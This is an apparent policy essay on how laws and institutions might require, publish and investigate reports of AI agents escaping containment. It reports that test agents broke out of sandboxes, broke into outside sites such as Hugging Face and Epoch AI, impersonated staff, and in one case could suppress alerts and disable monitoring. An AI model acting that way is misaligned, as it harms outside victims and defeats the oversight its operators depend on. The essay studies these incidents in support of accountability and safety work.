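The state laws and Article 55 of the EU AI Act place duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this leaves out too many of the people who run agents. By early 2026, developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of software tools for agents. About half of downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

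Matias and Zhang object to thresholds based on the computing power used in training, because an agent's risk also depends on how freely it acts, where it is deployed and which tools it has. The PocketOS incident is a good example, because the damage came from the agent's access to live data and had little to do with how much computing power was used to train the model.

Open-weight models create another gap, because their developers usually can't see what other people do with them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm (a program that spreads itself between machines) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties throughout the supply chain. These duties would help with careless businesses, but criminals running open models would not file reports, so regulators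 would still depend on victims to report attacks.

Reporting rules also fail to cover outside evaluators. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs ran in October. The firm gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break in and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they returned to the real site twice. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published information about the incident, although no regulator required them to.

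Neely argues from this that disclosure can work without a law, because each side knew the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are thin evidence. Disclosure without a law also works only when the victim notices the intrusion, and the owners of the systems that Anthropic's models entered often did not.

The main objection to a wider duty is again the number of reports. Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly reached more than four million users after its release in September. If one user in a thousand had an agent cross a boundary each month, Muse alone would produce 48,000 reports a year. Individual users should not have to file these reports. A law could require the company that runs the service to send counts, and require a business to report only when its own agent affects an outsider. Matias and Zhang also want officials to make reporting less burdensome, since they think the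 RAISE Act gives some companies a reason not to report.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would benefit from sharing that responsibility, but the principle is sound because each party has information the others lack. For example, a deployer knows what instructions it gave the agent and what damage resulted, while the developer may know that the same model has failed in the same way elsewhere.

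### The bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would require incident reports. None is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed definition. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident in the July version: theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer. The deception category keeps the state laws' conditions.

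Most importantly, theft of the weights and loss of control would no longer have to cause an injury to qualify. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July analysis of the bill, finds that three of the four triggers require no harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have had a much better chance of qualifying, because OpenAI would struggle to claim that it controlled agents that took over one of its own research clusters. Whether the May 26 escape qualified would depend on what "loss of control" means, so a drafter who borrows the phrase should define it.

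According to the same analysis, the bill shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier proposal to 72 hours. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and would have to set up a confidential channel within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. The public could also use the channel, but the July text did not protect whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for reporting an incident.

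The July version would also have overridden the three state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither the revised bill nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. The July definition may also have changed, so it needs checking against the revised text.

One of those rivals is the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists mandatory incident reporting and civil penalties for violations, but does not specify which events must be reported. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. That could matter as much as the trigger, because an evaluator who is present when an agent escapes doesn't have to wait for the company to report it.

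The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give developers a reason to prevent such actions, but also to write guarded reports. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even a law signed in January 2027 would leave the present gaps open until mid-2028.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the other rival, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe its licensing system but don't mention an incident trigger. Requiring approval before release would not by itself have revealed the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack.

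Two narrower bills deal with incidents more directly. One, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models and would require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to the design that Arnold and Llerena recommend. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* says that developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, and that the Commerce Department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Reportable events include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, so a failed attempt could count. According to the Office of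 Rep. Nathaniel Moran, companies would file an initial report and add to it as they learned more.

The bill would leave the exact thresholds to the Commerce Department, which would consult AI developers and other experts. Officials will need that help to write thresholds that engineers can apply. But developers would have an interest in setting them high, so the department could test any proposed threshold by checking which of the 2026 incidents it would cover.

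## What to publish so that others can learn

A public account of a containment failure can prompt other developers to check their own systems, while even a well-drafted reporting trigger only gets a report to an authority. OpenAI's statement of July 21, 2026, for example, led Anthropic to discover the three break-ins in its own hacking tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had a private channel. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share safety information about advanced models. The first participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An OpenAI team saw signs in May 2026 that agents were getting online, but Anthropic began its search only after the public statement in July. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent a private warning before then.

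The agreement may not have covered one. Its three categories are weaknesses in models (such as ways to bypass their safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. An agent that leaves a badly built sandbox fits none of these neatly, although the last category includes "model autonomy". The members could add containment failures as a fourth category, but the channel would still not reach the outside firms that run many of the tests, or developers that have not joined.

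Hoefer expects incident records to give evaluators real behaviour to test for, help insurers see which controls reduce risk, and help courts separate foreseeable failures from new ones. A public account reaches all three groups and other readers too. Arnold and Llerena say that academics, online sceptics and employees of rival companies asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in within days of the disclosure.

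### Confidential reports and public investigations elsewhere

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not voluntarily report their mistakes.

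Aviation uses separate reporting systems. Through one of them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to NASA, which runs the system because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and they have revealed hazards that no other source had.

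Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them and publishes its findings. The board cannot regulate or fine anyone. It lets the companies involved take part in its investigations, which gives them access to information and therefore a reason to cooperate. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions out of civil lawsuits for damages, although the facts it gathers can still be used.

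The US rail industry copied the confidential system, also with NASA in charge, but its version largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral host is therefore not enough to make such a system work. According to the same paper, the aviation model probably would not transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and have almost no labour unions to help run such programmes.

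Another difference is that aviation's confidential system mostly protects an individual who made a mistake, whereas AI companies would be seeking protection for themselves. A channel for individual engineers might be closer to the aviation system. For example, an engineer who found a test machine unexpectedly connected to the internet could report the hazard without naming an employer. But there are so few leading developers that the details would often identify the employer.

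The nuclear industry shares some incident reports confidentially and publishes others. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, and national systems send them lessons that apply elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes event reports that plant operators must file. Nuclear operators have worked under this openness for decades, which weakens the claim that companies will report honestly only if their reports are kept secret.

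Medicine offers evidence for both requiring reports and legally protecting them. Device manufacturers, who have a legal duty to report, submit about 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The real effect could be smaller, because physicians may not act as they said they would.

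Cybersecurity briefly had a body similar to the NTSB. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry, and it published three reviews. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the cause online for about four months after admitting the error to the board.

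A company would be unlikely to publish that finding about itself. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for companies in the industry it reviewed. The department dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. A board for AI would be harder to shut down if Congress created it by statute.

### What disclosure laws have achieved

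The best measurements come from breach notification laws, because US states adopted them at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after adoption, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average.

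Kesari (2023) compared states that changed their data breach laws with weighted combinations of states that had not. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kesari found that requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by discouraging unsafe practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

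These effects are useful but modest. A state with 1,000 complaints a year would have about 900 after a 10.1% fall. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft, since a notice can prompt a complaint from someone who would otherwise never have known about the theft.

The 10.1% figure measures the effect of telling an official, so it supports mandatory reporting more directly than it supports publication. It also may not transfer well to AI, because breach laws cover thousands of companies and the frontier AI laws cover only a few. The loophole result is easier to apply. Companies will probably use any broad exemption in a law on containment failures.

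### Eight items for a public account

A public account needs enough detail for somebody at another company to check whether the same thing could happen there. It can leave out contact details, the victim's private data and usually the names of staff, even if the confidential report includes them.

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and incentives | What the agent had to do, whether it was possible, and how the test scored it | Evaluators can recreate the pressure on the agent |
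| Safeguards | Which were on, which were off, and why | Users can judge whether the public product might do the same |
| Barrier | Whether it was missing, weak or working, and who had last checked it | Other operators can check their own |
| Discovery | What revealed the event, when, and any earlier signs | Readers can judge the monitoring |
| Runs reviewed | How many runs the company searched, and in how many the event could have happened | Researchers can calculate a rate |
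| Cause | Human errors and the agent's conduct, with the evidence for each | Developers can tell whether to fix a network, a model or both |
| Fixes | What has changed, and who tested it | Others can copy what works |
| Unknowns | Lost records, open questions and the date of the next update | Readers know how far to trust the rest |

Most of these items answer questions that Arnold and Llerena raised about the Hugging Face break-in, but the most useful details are sometimes mundane. Neely reports that after its agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website in October, Trajectory Labs disclosed an oversight gap that opened when a manager went on medical leave. The admission is embarrassing, but it lets any small testing team check for the same gap.

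The number of runs needs care because the incident rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Its later search found four in about 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because that search covered far more ordinary activity, while the first covered only hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. The first rate is more useful to someone planning a hacking test.

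Publishing an exact description of a software flaw can help attackers until the software's maker repairs it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, but sharing safety hazards is critical to learning. An example of a hazard is an agent that was given an impossible task and kept looking for other ways to score. Other developers need to know about this, and publishing it helps attackers very little.

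The company can put the dangerous details in a restricted annex. The annex would contain the exact flaws, the commands and any messages in which agents discussed methods. The company would give it to the makers of the affected software, the regulator and other developers that run similar environments, and could publish parts of it once the flaws are fixed.

A company could abuse an annex by hiding embarrassing facts in it. California's SB 53 has a sensible rule that would also work for accounts of incidents. When large developers publish the safety frameworks and other documents the law requires, they can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

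### Two accounts, scored

The next table scores OpenAI's August 26 account, together with METR's report from the same day, and Anthropic's first account of its own incidents, from July 30. "Full" counts as one point and "part" as half a point.

| Item | OpenAI and METR, August 26 | Anthropic, July 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Task and incentives | Full: names the test and explains that some tasks may be impossible | Full: describes the exercises and what the prompts told the models |
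| Safeguards | Full: filters and reasoning monitors were off | Part: concedes that the companies could have watched the logs during testing |
| Barrier | Full: working, but agents overcame it | Full: missing because of a misunderstanding |
| Discovery | Part: gives the May sightings, but not who knew what | Full: a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Runs reviewed | Part: about 1,200 agents out of "tens of thousands" | Full: 141,006 runs |
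| Cause | Part: explains the agents' motives, but leaves the role of training largely open | Part: blames operations, a view Anthropic later revised |
| Fixes | Part: lists new controls that METR did not test | Part: mostly checks the companies could have made |
| Unknowns | Full: METR lists the gaps in its evidence | Part: too confident about what the models believed |
| **Score out of 8** | **6** | **6** |

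OpenAI and Anthropic score equally but fall short in different ways. OpenAI gave its total only as "tens of thousands", so 1,200 agents could be anything from about 1% to 6% of it, which makes the rate hard to use. Anthropic counted well but judged the cause too early, a problem its September assessment largely corrected. This suggests publishing the facts within weeks and the cause once somebody has tested it.

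A second scorer might well change a few entries. The list also doesn't cover independence, and the August account was more independent because outsiders wrote part of it.

### What current law keeps secret

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US law imposes no broad duty to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour. The state laws require reports to officials, and California keeps those reports largely secret.

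SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law. It also exempts certain whistleblower reports and developers' summaries of the risks from using models internally. The state can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. These exemptions don't stop a developer from publishing its own account.

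From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report, anonymised and aggregated, on the incidents it has reviewed. The report cannot reveal anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. The first edition may contain very little, since Fischer and Presta found no breakout that clearly met the state's threshold.

Anonymity is also difficult with so few developers. If the office published that hundreds of agents had attacked a platform for sharing AI models, readers would know whose agents they were. Publishing only that one developer had reported one incident would teach them nothing. The office could follow aviation's example and describe the hazard without the event. For instance, it could warn that a developer and its contractor had each assumed the other had checked the network, which would tell every operator what to check without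 identifying anyone.

Sharing between governments has limits too. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict what officials can do with companies' assessments of internal use, even though these assessments may describe worrying behaviour that never becomes a reportable incident. The EU AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries that sign agreements to protect it. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

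### Candour and lawsuits

Companies have good reason to worry that a frank account will be used against them. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the break-in (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General.

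California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It uses the state's law against unfair business practices and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. No court has ruled on these allegations.

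The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

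*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents the company used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI should not have published either.

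But secrecy did not protect OpenAI, because in the complaint the state also criticizes the company for withholding information. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

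OpenAI disputes this account. It told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

That last complaint points to a problem with voluntary disclosure, whatever the merits of the case. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A company that publishes 27 incidents looks worse than a careless rival that publishes none. The remedy is to require every large developer to publish the same minimum information, including how many runs it reviewed.

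### The case for and against safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that information a company shares in good faith will not create legal trouble for it. GovAI recommends testing such arrangements to encourage early, candid reports. Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. Firms expecting a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and a reporting law can't recover evidence that was never saved.

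*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe. On December 7, the administration issued a memo asking agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies are expected to propose ways to ease liability for companies that come forward. A generous safe harbour for these companies would weaken the lawsuits that the October policy relies on.

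It is also unclear how much liability the memo could remove. Experts told Stanciuc that US law may not cover rogue agents, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects future conflicts over who pays. One obstacle to liability is that federal computer crime law requires intent. For now, an operator's clearest exposure may be to state lawsuits like California's, which a presidential memo cannot stop. The memo may not even cover a company's own agents, since it is about threats that companies face.

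The main argument against safe harbours is that a company could break into somebody's systems through carelessness, report it promptly and escape the consequences, while the victim still had to pay for the repairs. Aviation limits this risk by excluding accidents and crimes from its confidential reporting system.

A narrow safe harbour would avoid most of the problem. It would protect a company's later analysis, but not the original logs and messages, and would apply only if the company had already warned the victim. US patient safety law similarly protects analysis that hospitals send to designated safety organisations, but not the patient's medical record.

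Under that rule, plaintiffs could not have used the replays Anthropic ran for its September report. Those replays produced some of the year's best evidence about why agents misbehave. The companies Anthropic's models broke into could still have sued using the original transcripts. The rule would not have protected messages OpenAI staff wrote in May when they first saw signs of trouble, because those messages are evidence of what the company knew.

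### Who should investigate

| Investigator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can search all its records and rerun its models | Judges its own conduct |
| An evaluator the developer invites or hires | Brings outside expertise quickly | Depends on the developer for access and scope |
| A regulator or prosecutor | Can demand evidence and impose penalties | Companies become defensive |
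| An independent board | Can look for causes without deciding who is guilty | Does not yet exist for AI, and would need time and expert staff |

The developer has to investigate every case because nobody else can start as quickly. But outsiders need to check its conclusions about cause, as became clear when Anthropic changed its mind about its July incidents. METR's work at OpenAI was a clear improvement on self-investigation, but OpenAI set the period it covered.

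Legal powers alone don't solve the problem. California had subpoenas and still complains that OpenAI refused to provide details about all its known incidents. A company that expects a penalty will answer the question as its lawyers interpret it and disclose little else. Regulators also have an incentive to keep the number of incident reports low, because many reports can make them look bad.

Drawing partly on experience in transport, CSET recommends an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigation board seems best for the few worst cases. It could investigate events in which agents defeated a working barrier and harmed outsiders, plus any near miss that the developer could not explain.

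Such a board would need legal power to obtain logs and question staff, and it would need access to the model involved. Crash investigators keep the wreckage, but METR had to work without OpenAI's research model, which had been deactivated. The law should require developers to securely store any model involved in a serious incident and keep it available for supervised tests.

The board would need to publish faster than the NTSB, which often takes a year or more to release a final report. An AI company may have replaced the model several times by then. The board could publish the basic facts within 30 days and its findings on cause within six months, then correct them if later evidence required it. The board would struggle to find experts with no ties to AI companies. It could borrow specialists from the industry, as the NTSB does, but only its own staff should write the conclusions.

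### Following a lesson until somebody adopts it

A published lesson can easily go unused. By September, METR and Anthropic had both described agents that looked for other routes when their task was impossible or their target unreachable. Yet in October, Trajectory Labs gave an impossible task to agents that could still reach Epoch AI's live website.

Epoch responded by proposing three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before testing, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Someone now needs to record which evaluators adopt these standards.

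In transport, the NTSB addresses each recommendation to a named organisation, records the reply, and publishes whether the recommendation is open or closed and whether the response was acceptable. The organisation can refuse, but it does so publicly. GovAI similarly recommends requiring AI developers to plan how they will fix failures, and having someone follow up to make sure they do.

For containment failures, the public record could look like this. The entries are proposals based on the incidents of 2026.

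| Lesson | Who should act | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Check every route out of a closed environment before testing | Developers and outside evaluators | A dated test by somebody who did not build the environment |
| Make sure the automatic stop works | Developers | A drill in which it ends a run without human help |
| Keep one log that agents cannot alter | Developers and outside evaluators | A failed attempt to change it from inside the test |
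| Give agents a working way to quit an impossible task | Developers and outside evaluators | Runs in which agents use it |

A company's promise to fix a problem should not be enough to close an entry on a public tracker. On August 26, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. Twenty-five days later, another of its agents got online. The monitoring worked, but the automatic stop failed. On a public tracker, the monitoring entry might have moved closer to completion while the entries for isolation and internet access stayed open.

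As Hoefer notes, the federal guidance recommends that operators write after-action reports and strengthen their controls before restarting a system, but it is voluntary. Insurers could add some pressure. Neely points out that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because nobody else was testing whether new electrical devices would burn buildings down. An insurer could charge more to cover a developer whose entries stayed open, or refuse to cover its tests until someone outside the company had checked the repairs.
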